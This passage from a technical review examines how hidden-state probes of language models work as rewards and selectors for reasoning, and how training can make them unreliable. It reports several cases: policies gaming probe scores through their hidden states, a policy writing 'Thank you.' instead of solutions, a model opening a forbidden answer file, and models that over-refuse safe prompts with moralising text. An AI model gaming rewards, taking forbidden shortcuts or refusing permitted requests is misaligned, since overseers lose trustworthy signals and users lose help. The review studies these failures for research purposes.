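Sun and colleagues had more success. They averaged the hidden states of correct GSM8K traces at each step, and when a new trace's hidden state was too far from the average for that step, they moved it back towards the average. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those with seven, but hardly changed on shorter problems. The percentages fit groups of 171 and 65 problems, which would make the net gains 13 and 5 problems.

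This is good evidence that changing hidden states can improve reasoning. It is less clear that the gain has to do with correctness, because Sun and colleagues report no control with random directions or with the average path of incorrect traces. Pulling an unusual hidden state back into a familiar range might help even if the average came from incorrect traces.

Reinforcement learning can also find useful vectors. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training only the vectors added to a frozen model matched full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics benchmarks. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) examined such vectors and found that the one in the last layer mainly made opening words such as "To" and "Step" more probable. A fixed vector can therefore improve reasoning without representing correctness.

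Models seem to use some signals about their own answers. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on Countdown, the puzzle behind ChainSearch, and found that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop it from verifying its answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence reduced the share of questions it declined to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%.

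However, it is much easier to steer a model into declining to answer than into answering correctly. When Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown", the models declined 18 to 44 percentage points more of the questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. Among wrong answers where at least one of five further samples had been right, steering corrected 3–11%, and a random direction corrected 6–9%.

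### What a failed steering test means for a reward

Yuan and colleagues compare the probe to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but can't cure it. The comparison describes their result fairly, but it doesn't count against using the probe as a reward, because a doctor can still use a thermometer to find out which of several treatments worked.

The probe's score affects a policy-gradient update only through the advantage. An attempt that scores above its group's average becomes more probable, whether or not adding the probe's direction w to the hidden states would have helped. A process reward model is separate from the policy, so its score doesn't provide a direction for steering the policy's hidden states. Setlur and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues, still improved their policies with such scores.

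A failed steering test counts more heavily against training that sends gradients through the probe. For a linear probe with output p, the gradient with respect to the hidden state is

∂p/∂h = p(1 − p)w

so this kind of training changes the weights to move hidden states along w, much as steering does. If moving along w doesn't make answers more accurate, such training could easily raise the score without improving the reasoning.

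A probe used as a reward on sampled text has to rank attempts at the same problem. In the looped-model study, all seven kinds of steering vector failed, but a probe picked a correct answer in 27 of 32 groups of four finished answers. Random choice would have picked one in 20.7 groups on average, and simple features such as length did so in 24. The steering vectors came from older probes, so the comparison between steering and ranking isn't exact, but it does show that a null steering result doesn't rule out useful ranking. The weak selection results from Yuan and colleagues are therefore a better reason than their steering results to doubt their probe as a reward. They did not test reinforcement learning on its scores.

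Steering can move hidden states along w and raise the probe's score without improving the answers, so using the score as a reward is risky. If the probe reads the policy's own hidden states during training, weight updates might have the same effect. A frozen reader model prevents this because its hidden states depend only on the text, but the policy can still learn to write text that the probe overrates. A probe that ranks well before training can also fail as a reward. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Countdown study that also tests steering, reports that performance collapsed when a near-perfect correctness probe was added to the reward.

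## Choosing among sampled solutions and steps

Selection is a less risky use of a probe's scores. The model attempts a problem several times and answers with the highest-scoring attempt. The model's weights don't change, but the probe still has to rank attempts at the same problem, as it would if its scores were rewards.

### How far selection can change the output

Best-of-N can only return something the model has written. If the model writes a text with probability p, that text appears among N attempts with probability at most N·p, so selection can't make it more than N times as likely. If the model produces a bizarre text once in a million attempts, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million, however high its probe score.

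The average change is smaller than this limit. Let u be the share of the model's attempts that score below a given attempt. That attempt wins only if the N − 1 others all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). It could be any of the N, so selection multiplies its probability by N·u^(N−1). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning attempts. For the winner, log u averages −1/N, so

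KL = log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

In nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the divergence is 0.6 at N = 4, 1.8 at N = 16 and 3.2 at N = 64. If attempts can tie, the divergence is lower, so the formula gives an upper limit.

A probe that scores steps can also select while the model is writing. The model proposes N versions of the next step, the probe picks one, and the model continues from there. Over T steps, selection can make a text at most Nᵀ times as probable, and the limit on the divergence is T times that of a single selection among N. With five proposals at each of six steps, these limits are 15,625 and 4.9 nats, so step-by-step selection relies much more heavily on the scores than a single selection does.

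Picking the highest-scoring attempt from a larger sample can lower accuracy even when the probe ranks well overall. Suppose half of all attempts are correct, and the probe scores them above every wrong attempt except one unusual kind, which makes up 2% of all attempts and gets the highest scores. The AUROC is 0.96. The top-scoring attempt is correct only when the sample contains a correct attempt and none of the unusual kind, which happens 87% of the time with 4 attempts, 72% with 16 and 27% with 64.

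### SWIFT

Guo and colleagues designed their probe, SWIFT (Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique), for best-of-N selection. They first checked that a linear method could work. For each of 3,000 MATH examples, they averaged Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states over all tokens, compressed the average to 50 numbers and trained a linear classifier to predict whether the solution was correct. On held-out examples, the classifier was right about 80% of the time at every layer. Always predicting "wrong" would be right only slightly more than half the time, since the model solves 47% of their MATH test problems. But the test compares solutions to different problems, so part of the classifier's accuracy may come from detecting which problems are hard.

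SWIFT joins the hidden states of all layers for token t into one long vector h(t). One linear map turns this vector into two numbers, a reward r(t) and a raw gate value, and a sigmoid squeezes the gate value into a weight g(t) between 0 and 1. The score of the whole trace is the weighted average

R = [g(1)·r(1) + … + g(T)·r(T)] / [g(1) + … + g(T)]

where T is now the number of tokens. If three tokens have rewards of 2, −4 and 1 and gates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the score is (1.8 − 0.4 + 0.5) / 1.5 = 1.27. The negative token hardly counts because its gate is nearly closed. Training treats sigmoid(R) as the predicted probability that the final answer is correct and minimises the logistic loss, so the gates need no labels of their own.

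For Llama-3.1-8B, h(t) has 33 × 4,096 entries, from the 32 layers and the token embeddings that enter the first layer. SWIFT uses two weights per entry, or about 270,000 parameters. A version that used only four layers had about 33,000 parameters and was almost as accurate, averaging 74.5% over three mathematics datasets, compared with 74.6% for the full version. Removing the gate reduced accuracy more, from an average of 57.5% to 54.8% on MATH.

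Guo and colleagues trained a separate SWIFT for each model and dataset on 6,000 problems with eight attempts each, and tested it on 500 others. The table shows the percentage of MATH problems solved with one attempt and with the best of 4, 16 and 64. Skywork-8B, UltraRM-13B and Eurus-7B are existing reward models that read text. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Eurus-7B on the solutions used to train SWIFT.

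| Model and grader | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SWIFT | 39.0 | 49.8 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork-8B | 39.0 | 43.8 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, UltraRM-13B | 39.0 | 44.6 | 47.4 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned Eurus-7B | 39.0 | 42.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT | 47.2 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Skywork-8B | 47.2 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
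| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraRM-13B | 47.2 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned Eurus-7B | 47.2 | 51.8 | 53.0 | 50.2 |
| Ministral-8B, SWIFT | 51.0 | 57.8 | 61.6 | 62.8 |
| Ministral-8B, Skywork-8B | 51.0 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| Ministral-8B, UltraRM-13B | 51.0 | 53.6 | 53.0 | 54.0 |
| Ministral-8B, fine-tuned Eurus-7B | 51.0 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 57.2 |

SWIFT performs best in all nine best-of-N settings. With 500 problems, each percentage has a standard error of about two points, so some individual differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be.

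The fine-tuned Eurus-7B is the fairest comparison, because the other reward models had no training on these models' solutions. SWIFT beat it by an average of 8.0 points on code comprehension, 6.4 on MATH, 4.9 on multiple-choice algebra and 3.0 on choosing plausible story continuations, but by less than one point on GSM8K and a coin-flip puzzle. On those last two datasets, much of SWIFT's advantage over existing reward models therefore seems to come from training on the right model's solutions rather than from hidden states. The fine-tuning adjusted only small added matrices, so more thorough fine-tuning might have closed more of the gap.

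The main comparison also leaves out choosing the most common answer among the N attempts, a strong baseline that needs no grader. In the selection test by Yuan and colleagues, this baseline beat their probe by 13 points with the 3B model.

### When more samples stop helping

Guo and colleagues describe SWIFT's accuracy as rising with the number of attempts, which is true on average but not in every setting. With Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, accuracy dropped from 54.6% with 16 attempts to 53.6% with 64. The difference is only five problems and may be chance, but the model wrote four times as many solutions for no gain. Averaged over the three models, MATH accuracy rises from 45.7% with one attempt to 54.3%, then to 58.5% with 16 and 59.7% with 64. The last increase is small even though the extra attempts raise the limit on the divergence by 1.3 nats.

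Some of the larger reward models fare much worse:

| Grader | Model and dataset | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 53.0 | 54.8 | 49.8 | 43.4 |
| Eurus-7B | Ministral-8B, multiple-choice algebra | 56.6 | 48.4 | 34.6 | 27.2 |
| Eurus-7B, fine-tuned | Ministral-8B, multiple-choice algebra | 56.6 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 71.0 |

Math-Shepherd, a process reward model trained on GSM8K problems, did about ten points worse when choosing among 64 attempts than a single random attempt. It evidently gives some wrong solutions very high scores, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one. It raised Ministral-8B's accuracy on the same dataset from 79.6% to 86.8%, so the problem is in how it scores particular models' solutions.

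After Eurus-7B was fine-tuned on Ministral-8B's own solutions, its accuracy on algebra no longer fell as N grew. A grader apparently needs to be trained on the kind of text it will score, which is difficult if reinforcement learning keeps changing that text.

### Selecting traces and steps with ReProbe

Ni and colleagues tested ReProbe, their step-scoring transformer, on selecting both whole traces and individual steps. To select whole traces, they sampled ten per problem in mathematics and question answering and five in planning, then kept the one whose lowest step score was highest. To select steps, they used beam search with five partial traces at a time. Qwen3-8B wrote five possible next steps for each partial trace, and they kept the five highest-scoring of these 25 candidates.

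The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "Probe" is the hidden-state version trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels, and "PRM" is the seven-billion-parameter process reward model by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues. A perfect selector picks a correct attempt whenever there is one.

| Dataset | One attempt | Best-of-N, probe | Best-of-N, PRM | Best-of-N, perfect | Beam, probe | Beam, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
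| MATH | 92.4 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 99.3 | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| GSM8K | 95.6 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 95.4 |
| ProofNet | 74.1 | 74.1 | 76.0 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| Trips | 8.1 | 15.0 | 7.2 | 36.2 | 13.4 | 13.1 |
| Calendar | 23.5 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 60.5 | 48.0 | 41.5 |
| StrategyQA | 86.8 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 98.3 | 96.7 | 79.2 |
| ScienceQA | 92.7 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 83.6 |

Choosing among whole traces improves accuracy modestly. Averaged over these datasets, a single attempt is right 67.6% of the time, the probe's choice 69.9%, the process reward model's choice 69.5%, and a perfect selector's choice 84.4%. The probe achieves about a seventh of the possible improvement. On GSM8K, choosing the most common answer is more accurate (97.6%) than using the probe. The probe was better at detecting wrong planning steps, but this led to clearly better choices of traces only on Trips.

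The probe's lead is larger in beam search, where it averages 76.6% and the process reward model averages 70.6%. Beam search also generates more text, about as much as 25 complete attempts, so step-by-step selection may not account for all of the improvement over best-of-N. It doesn't help on every dataset. Qwen3-8B scored 92.4% on MATH with one attempt, and none of the six graders that Ni and colleagues tried in beam search reached that score. If the test problems were the same, choosing steps by score lowered the model's accuracy. One possible reason is that the training labels record whether a step is correct, not how much it improves the chance of success, so safe but unhelpful steps can score highest.

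Results were weaker in thinking mode. Ni and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B make ten attempts per problem on five datasets, where a single attempt was right 52.8% of the time on average. Using the probe to choose among the attempts raised this to 60.6%, but so did choosing the attempt to which the model gave the highest probability, which requires no training. The best process reward model reached 63.0%. On ScienceQA, the probe's choices were right less often (45.9%) than a single attempt (48.3%).

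The probe is faster than the process reward models, but by less than the difference in size suggests. It scored 500 MATH solutions one at a time in 13 to 14 seconds, excluding the time to generate them. The process reward model by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues took 34 seconds, although it has about 800 times as many parameters. Several others took more than five minutes, partly because of their software. One model with 1.5 billion parameters took 17 seconds, while another of the same size took more than eight minutes. The probe also saves the memory a second language model would occupy.

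### Selecting chains of internal computation

*Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) applies selection to Huginn-3.5B, a model that does much of its reasoning without generating text. The model passes its hidden states through the same block of layers 32 times by default before it produces output. The paper treats the state after each pass as one step in a chain of thought. The chain starts from random noise, so repeated runs can lead to different answers.

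Their classifier predicts from this chain whether the answer is correct. They trained versions on the first step only, the first two steps, and so on up to all 32. AUROC rose over the early steps and then levelled off, near 1 on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and around 0.8 on MBPP, a set of programming tasks. However, even the first step of the chain can reflect the whole answer, because the classifier averages the states over every token of the output. These results therefore don't show that a probe can judge a written solution before it is complete. The classifier is also large, with roughly 600 million parameters in its two transformer layers by the dimensions given, about a sixth as many as Huginn.

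Best-of-N always takes the highest score, but Du and colleagues make the choice partly random. They sample N chains, pick one at random and accept it with probability

exp((r − r_max) / β)

where r is its score and r_max the highest score in the sample. If they reject it, they pick again. With β = 0.1 and scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the three chains win about 73%, 27% and 0.5% of the time. A very small β turns the rule into best-of-N, while a very large one makes the choice uniform. The rule maximises the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, an objective that is also common in reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues give the same reason for the penalty as one would in training: the classifier makes mistakes, and unrestricted selection may exploit them.

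On GSM8K, this raised Huginn's accuracy from 32.6% to 38.5%, while choosing the most common answer gave 33.3%. On SVAMP, accuracy rose only from 51.7% to 53.8%, even though the classifier's AUROC there was 0.99. Part of that AUROC may reflect differences between problems. Huginn's attempts at the same problem may also rarely disagree, since choosing the most common answer didn't help.

Du and colleagues also tested four ordinary language models, using the sequence of layers as the chain. With 20 samples per problem, their method beat choosing the most common answer in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On SVAMP, it raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 47.3% to 77.6%, compared with 59.8% for choosing the most common answer. These models were fairly weak, so a selector had more room to improve accuracy than it does with Qwen3-8B on MATH.

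### What selection reveals about a reward

SWIFT's gains on MATH can't come from recognising difficult problems, because difficulty is the same for every attempt at a problem. Used as rewards on MATH problems, its scores would tend to favour correct attempts.

They wouldn't necessarily identify the steps responsible. In Guo and colleagues' printed examples, SWIFT's largest contributions often come from numbers, the box around the final answer and the marker that ends the model's turn. In one wrong solution by Llama-3.1-8B, that marker contributed −18.63, the most negative value of any token. SWIFT's scores may mainly reflect the finished answer, and Guo and colleagues didn't test it on unfinished traces. ReProbe's beam search is more direct evidence for step scores, but on MATH, choosing high-scoring steps didn't always lead to more correct answers.

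Best-of-N also depends only on which attempt the probe scores highest, whereas a policy-gradient update uses every attempt's score and is affected by the size of the gaps between them. A probe that reliably gives a correct attempt the top score but scores the rest almost at random could be a good selector and a noisy reward.

The largest difference is that the effects of selection compound during training. Suppose a model learns to reproduce the winners of best-of-4 exactly, and the process then repeats with the new model. Each round can make a text up to four times as likely, so ten rounds can make it up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. A text that was too rare to matter in any single selection could become the model's usual answer. A policy could come to write "Thank you." instead of a solution in this way, as in the runs by Cheng and colleagues, while best-of-16 from the original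 model would almost never produce such a text. Even the near-perfect Countdown probe, which Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested by selecting among 16 attempts, failed as part of a reward.

Nor can selection show whether a probe would stay accurate once training changes the hidden states.

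## How training changes what a probe reads

Reinforcement learning can make a probe's scores unreliable in three ways. Updates to the policy's weights change the hidden states that a given text produces. The policy also starts to write kinds of text that were not in the probe's training data. Both are forms of probe drift and can happen even if the probe plays no part in the reward. The third way, gaming, happens only when the probe's score is part of the reward, because the policy is then trained to write more of the text that the probe scores too highly.

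### Drift and gaming

Suppose a correctness probe gives the line "12 × 15 = 180" a score of 0.9 and "12 × 15 = 170" a score of 0.2. After some training updates, the policy computes different hidden states for the same two lines, and the unchanged probe now scores them 0.6 and 0.5, which barely separates the correct line from the incorrect one.

If the policy starts writing its calculations as code, a probe trained only on ordinary sentences may give them arbitrary scores. This can happen even when the hidden states come from an unchanged copy of the original model. Changing only the format made the probe by Sun and colleagues much less accurate.

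A policy can game a probe only if the probe has a flaw it can exploit. If the words "I have checked this" add 0.1 to any line's score, the policy can increase its reward by adding them to every line, including after "170".

*PAIR* (2026) reports a more realistic flaw in probes that score the turns of an agent, a language model that works on a task over several turns. The test starts from a prefix containing an error and compares two possible next turns, one consistent with the error and one that repairs it. In the pencil problem, these could be "170 + 8 = 178" and a line that redoes the multiplication. Three hidden-state probes had AUROCs at or below chance, so they tended to score the consistent turn higher. A policy rewarded by such a probe could learn to stop correcting itself. The test is built from cases where consistency and correctness conflict, so it doesn't show how often they conflict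 in ordinary traces.

Researchers can use recorded traces to separate the effects of changed weights from those of changed text. To test the effect of the weights, they run old traces through the trained policy, which changes the hidden states while the text stays the same. To test the effect of the text, they run new traces through the original model. If the average probe score rises but a verifier finds no more correct answers, the policy may be gaming the probe. Drift can produce the same pattern, so researchers also need a control run that leaves the probe out of the reward.

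### Drift without a probe in the reward

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured drift in a model that never trained on a probe's score. The study used public checkpoints of the open model Olmo-3-7B, saved during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Its test prompts list pairs of words such as "lock: balance", add distracting text and then ask which word was paired with "lock". A linear probe predicts the answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

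A probe trained on the base model dropped from 86.4% accuracy to 71.4% over the run. A probe refitted on each checkpoint's hidden states dropped only to 79.2%. The prompts don't depend on what the policy writes, so the loss comes from changes in the hidden states. Refitting avoided about half of it. The other half may be information that a linear probe can no longer read, but the size of that loss is uncertain because elsewhere the paper reports no clear trend for a refitted probe on this run. This probe reads word pairs, so a correctness probe may drift faster or more slowly.

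*Right Makes Might* tracked hidden states from correct rollouts while Qwen3-4B trained on outcome rewards alone. At the position it measured, these states became more alike early in training, but the similarity broke down around steps 400 to 500. Both the weights and the text had changed by then, so the result doesn't separate their effects. But it suggests that a probe relying on the shared pattern could work for hundreds of steps and then fail suddenly.

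### Two routes from the score to the weights

Once the score is part of the reward, training can raise it by changing either the text or the hidden states. Let θ be the policy's weights, h_θ(τ) the hidden states it computes for a trace τ, and g the probe. The average score over all possible traces is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(τ) · g(h_θ(τ))

The weights appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two terms. Replacing ∇π with π · ∇ log π turns both into averages over sampled traces:

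∇J = E[g · ∇ log π_θ(τ)] + E[∇g(h_θ(τ))]

The gradient of the expected score g has two terms. The term with ∇ log π is the ordinary policy gradient, which makes high-scoring traces more probable. The term with ∇g changes the hidden states of a fixed trace to raise its score, even if the policy keeps writing the same text. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same split for a score used as a penalty.

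For example, a policy might write trace A, which scores 0.8, half the time and trace B, which scores 0.4, the other half, for an average score of 0.6. Writing A three quarters of the time would raise the average to 0.7. Changing B's hidden states until B scores 0.6 would also raise it to 0.7, but without changing the policy's answers.

Standard reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed number and uses only the policy gradient. Fel and colleagues call a probe score used this way "detached", and call it "attached" when training also follows the gradient through the probe.

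Detaching the score does not freeze the reader model. If the probe reads the current policy, the same weights determine both what the policy writes and which hidden states it computes. A small update of size η in direction d changes the score of a fixed trace by approximately

η · (∇g · d)

regardless of why training made the update. With a detached score, d contains no term aimed at raising this trace's score, so the side effect can go either way. With an attached score, d also includes ∇g, which adds η · |∇g|² to the change and can only push the score up. Detaching therefore removes the direct pressure on the hidden states, but side effects can still accumulate over many updates.

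### Frozen readers and refitted probes

Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model prevents both effects, so the policy can change its score only by changing what it writes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy for this reason.

Whether to refit the probe is a separate choice, which gives four combinations:

| Reader model | Probe | What can change the score of a fixed text | Extra cost |
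|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Fixed | Every policy update | Almost none |
| Current policy | Refitted | Policy updates and refits | Labels, and reading the labelled traces again |
| Frozen copy | Fixed | Nothing | Reading each rollout with the copy |
| Frozen copy | Refitted | Refits | Labels for new text, and reading each rollout with the copy |

Using a frozen model to compute the probe's inputs loses some of the computational saving that made probes attractive, because a second model has to process every rollout. This adds little computation if training already passes each rollout through a frozen copy of the original model to penalise divergence from it, because those passes compute the hidden states anyway.

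A probe can be refitted by passing old labelled traces through the current policy and training on the new hidden states. This corrects for changes in the hidden states without new labels, provided the old labels still apply. It doesn't correct for new kinds of text or for phrases the policy has learned to exploit. Correcting for those requires labels for recent rollouts, which take a lot of work to produce when the labels describe individual steps.

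The way a probe pools token scores also matters. As responses get longer, a sum of positive scores grows, a maximum stays the same or rises, and a mean gives less weight to a single mistake.

### Penalising a forbidden shortcut

Fel and colleagues compared several of these designs in reinforcement learning, but their probes penalised an unwanted behaviour rather than rewarding correctness. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B learned a version of the Countdown arithmetic puzzle in which it must read the numbers from a file. The prompt gives a range for the target, and the target is always the lowest number in that range. The exact target is in a second file, which the model is told not to open.

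A verifier gives a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n for a correct solution on the nth attempt and 0 for a failure. A correct solution receives 1 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second, whether or not the model has opened the forbidden file.

The probe measured how strongly the hidden states at layer 19 indicated use of a forbidden shortcut. Fel and colleagues standardised each rollout's highest token score within its group of 32 and subtracted up to 0.4 times the result from the reward, so a rollout two standard deviations above average could lose 0.8. Standardising cancels any shift or rescaling that affects all 32 scores equally, so these simple kinds of drift don't change the reward.

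Without the penalty, the share of rollouts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving (without the file) fell to zero. A penalty based on a random direction didn't prevent this. Every version of the probe's penalty nearly eliminated file opening, and honest solving reached 0.96 to 0.98. It made little difference here whether the probe read the current policy or a frozen model, or whether the score was attached.

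The trained models differed on a task they hadn't trained on, solving chess puzzles when a forbidden solution file was available. They solved 71% of the puzzles honestly after training with a frozen reader and 48% to 60% after training with the policy's own hidden states, compared with 26% for the original model. All of the penalised models opened the file in at most 0.4% of cases, so the gap between them is in solving rather than cheating.

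Freezing the reader may not have caused that gap. The paper calls the reader a frozen copy but identifies it as Qwen3.6-35B, a different and larger model than the policy. If that name is right, the readers being compared also differ in size and training. The figures are averages of three runs per method, which is few for a result on an unfamiliar task.

Fel and colleagues also tested how well the original probe still worked on the trained policies. They passed recorded rollouts from the base model through later checkpoints, so only the hidden states could differ. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) started at 0.98. With an attached score it fell to 0.57 by update 150, close to chance, while with the other methods it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A refitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint, including those trained with an attached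 score, so the information was still present in a linear form.

These recoveries were measured on old text, so a refitted probe might not remain accurate on the text the trained policy writes. Balanced accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold, so a uniform shift in the scores could lower balanced accuracy without affecting a standardised reward.

### Training on the score alone

In their second experiment, Fel and colleagues used AUROC, which such a shift doesn't affect. This time they trained two models to avoid harmful answers: Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct without its usual tendency to refuse. No verifier rewarded useful answers, although a separate penalty kept each policy close to a teacher model.

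The table gives results for Mistral, then Llama. Harmfulness is an automatic judge's score on prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoints, and lower is better. "Mean difference" is the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and safe answers. Both policy-reading methods refit their direction after every update.

| Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | AUROC of original probe |
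|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Probe on current policy, attached | 0.21 / 0.30 | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Mean difference on current policy, detached | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| Mean difference on frozen copy | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.85 |

The attached method, which sends gradients through the probe's score, does worst on harmfulness and damages the original probe most, but it also refuses fewer safe prompts. It differs from the other methods in ways besides the gradient, so Fel and colleagues ran a closer comparison with the same probe as a detached reward. The original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86, so the damage seems to come mainly from the gradients. Reading a frozen copy instead of the current policy had no consistent advantage in these 50 updates, with one run per setting.

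When the score was attached, refitting the probe after every update greatly reduced harmfulness. After 50 updates, harmfulness on another set of prompts was still 0.53 to 0.62 with a fixed probe but 0.05 to 0.07 with a refitted one, although the policies trained with refitting answered only 36% to 52% of safe prompts. This fits the derivation above, which shows that training against a fixed probe can lower the probe's harmfulness score by changing the hidden states while the answers stay harmful. Refitting prevents this for a while. With or without refitting, the original probe's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64, while a newly fitted linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86.

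A probe can still work after training changes the concept's direction. Training Mistral with the frozen-copy reward rotated its mean-difference direction for harmfulness by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. Measuring the similarity between the old and new directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe.

The frozen reader kept the policy from changing the score through hidden states, but with longer training the policy could still score well by writing useless text. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, harmfulness was still 0.01 and the original probe's AUROC was about 0.85. But answers to harmful prompts had grown to the 256-token limit and consisted of moralising or repeated refusals, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts, respectively.

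### Rewarding a high score

Wolf and colleagues' experiment is closer to training on a correctness reward in one respect, because the policy had to raise the probe's score. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to write programming puzzles that another model, the solver, would solve in one to three of eight attempts. Running the solver eight times for every puzzle is slow, so they used a probe on a frozen copy to predict whether a puzzle would fall in that range. The probe's balanced accuracy for the smaller of two solvers was only 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

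Even this weak probe was useful. In tests with the real solver, the share of puzzles in the target range rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. Part of the gain came from a separate check that penalised invalid puzzles, and the share of valid puzzles rose from 67% to 91%. Among valid puzzles, the share in the target range rose from about 15% to 22%.

After training, about 74% of the puzzles were about sorting or order, whereas the most common topic before training made up 32%. The puzzles were more often of the right difficulty, so this wasn't gaming in the strict sense. But the policy had concentrated on one kind of text that scored well, and neither the probe nor the validity check rewarded variety.

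Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced the concentration on one topic only to 69%, and it reduced the share of useful puzzles to 17.3%. In a small further test, Wolf and colleagues collected the policy's valid puzzles that the probe had wrongly scored as useful and trained an additional probe with them as negative examples. This kept most of the gain without the same concentration, but finding such puzzles requires the compute-intensive solver that the probe was meant to replace.

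The frozen reader could also score text from other models. With the same reader and probe, Mistral-7B's share of useful programming puzzles rose from 5.2% to 9.6%, while Phi-3.5-mini improved less. A probe can therefore still work when a different model writes the text, but Wolf and colleagues warn that a fixed probe can degrade as the policy moves further from its starting point.

### From these results to a correctness reward

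The two gradient routes exist for any differentiable probe, so the case for detaching the score also applies to probes for correctness, but the success rates may not carry over. On Countdown, the policy learned to solve problems from the verifier, and the probe only had to discourage one way of solving them. The honest solving rates of 0.96 to 0.98 are therefore not evidence that a policy could learn to solve the problems from a probe.

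Opening a forbidden file is also a distinct event, which the probe could detect almost perfectly before training. The correctness of a reasoning step is often much harder to detect. Bulut's reconstructed probe did no better than chance when comparing early reasoning from attempts at the same problem, so freezing it would only preserve a useless score.

A policy can avoid a penalty by leaving a forbidden file alone. But to earn a high correctness score, it must either reason better or write text that resembles good reasoning, and the second may be easier to learn. The probes in *PAIR* suggest that being consistent with an earlier mistake could be enough to earn a high score.

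Refitting is also harder when the probe estimates continuation value. An old rollout that opened the forbidden file is still an example of that behaviour after the policy changes, but a prefix from which the original policy succeeded 30% of the time may lead to success 80% of the time after training. Running the new policy on the old trace updates the hidden states but leaves the label at 0.3, so keeping the probe accurate also requires sampling new continuations.

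## Training on a hidden-state reward without a verifier

If a probe's score is the only reward, training helps only as long as answers with higher scores are more often correct. Yeung and Ramaswamy tested this in a June 2026 Stanford course project, using a probe that was unusually accurate before training began. They rewarded a single score at the end of the reasoning rather than one per step. The result also matters for step rewards, because without a verifier, rewarding changes in a probe's score amounts to rewarding the last score.

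### The Countdown probe

In this version of Countdown, the model has to reach a target using each of three or four numbers exactly once. For example, it can reach 62 from 97, 11 and 46 with 97 − 46 + 11. The verifier gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 if there is no readable answer.

Yeung and Ramaswamy started from a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that another researcher had fine-tuned on worked examples. It solved 28.6% of 50 test problems at first, and 53.5% after 100 updates on the verifier's rewards. They trained it with RLOO, which computes each rollout's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts for the same problem.

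They then fitted linear probes on layer 16 to predict whether the model's next answer would be correct. The table gives AUROC on 406 problems outside the training pool.

| Position read by the probe | Fine-tuned model | Verifier-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| End of the reasoning, before the answer | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| Phrases such as "this works" | 0.887 | 0.852 |
| Random positions in the reasoning | 0.562 | 0.562 |

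At the end of a trace, the AUROC within single problems averaged 0.927 for the verifier-trained model, so problem difficulty alone doesn't explain the high score. This is far above the chance-level result Bulut obtained for early reasoning. By the end, the model has usually tried several expressions and calculated their values, so the probe may only have to detect whether the search succeeded. Even random directions in the hidden states reached AUROCs of up to 0.74. But at random positions in the reasoning, the probes were barely better than chance, so they could hardly have graded individual steps.

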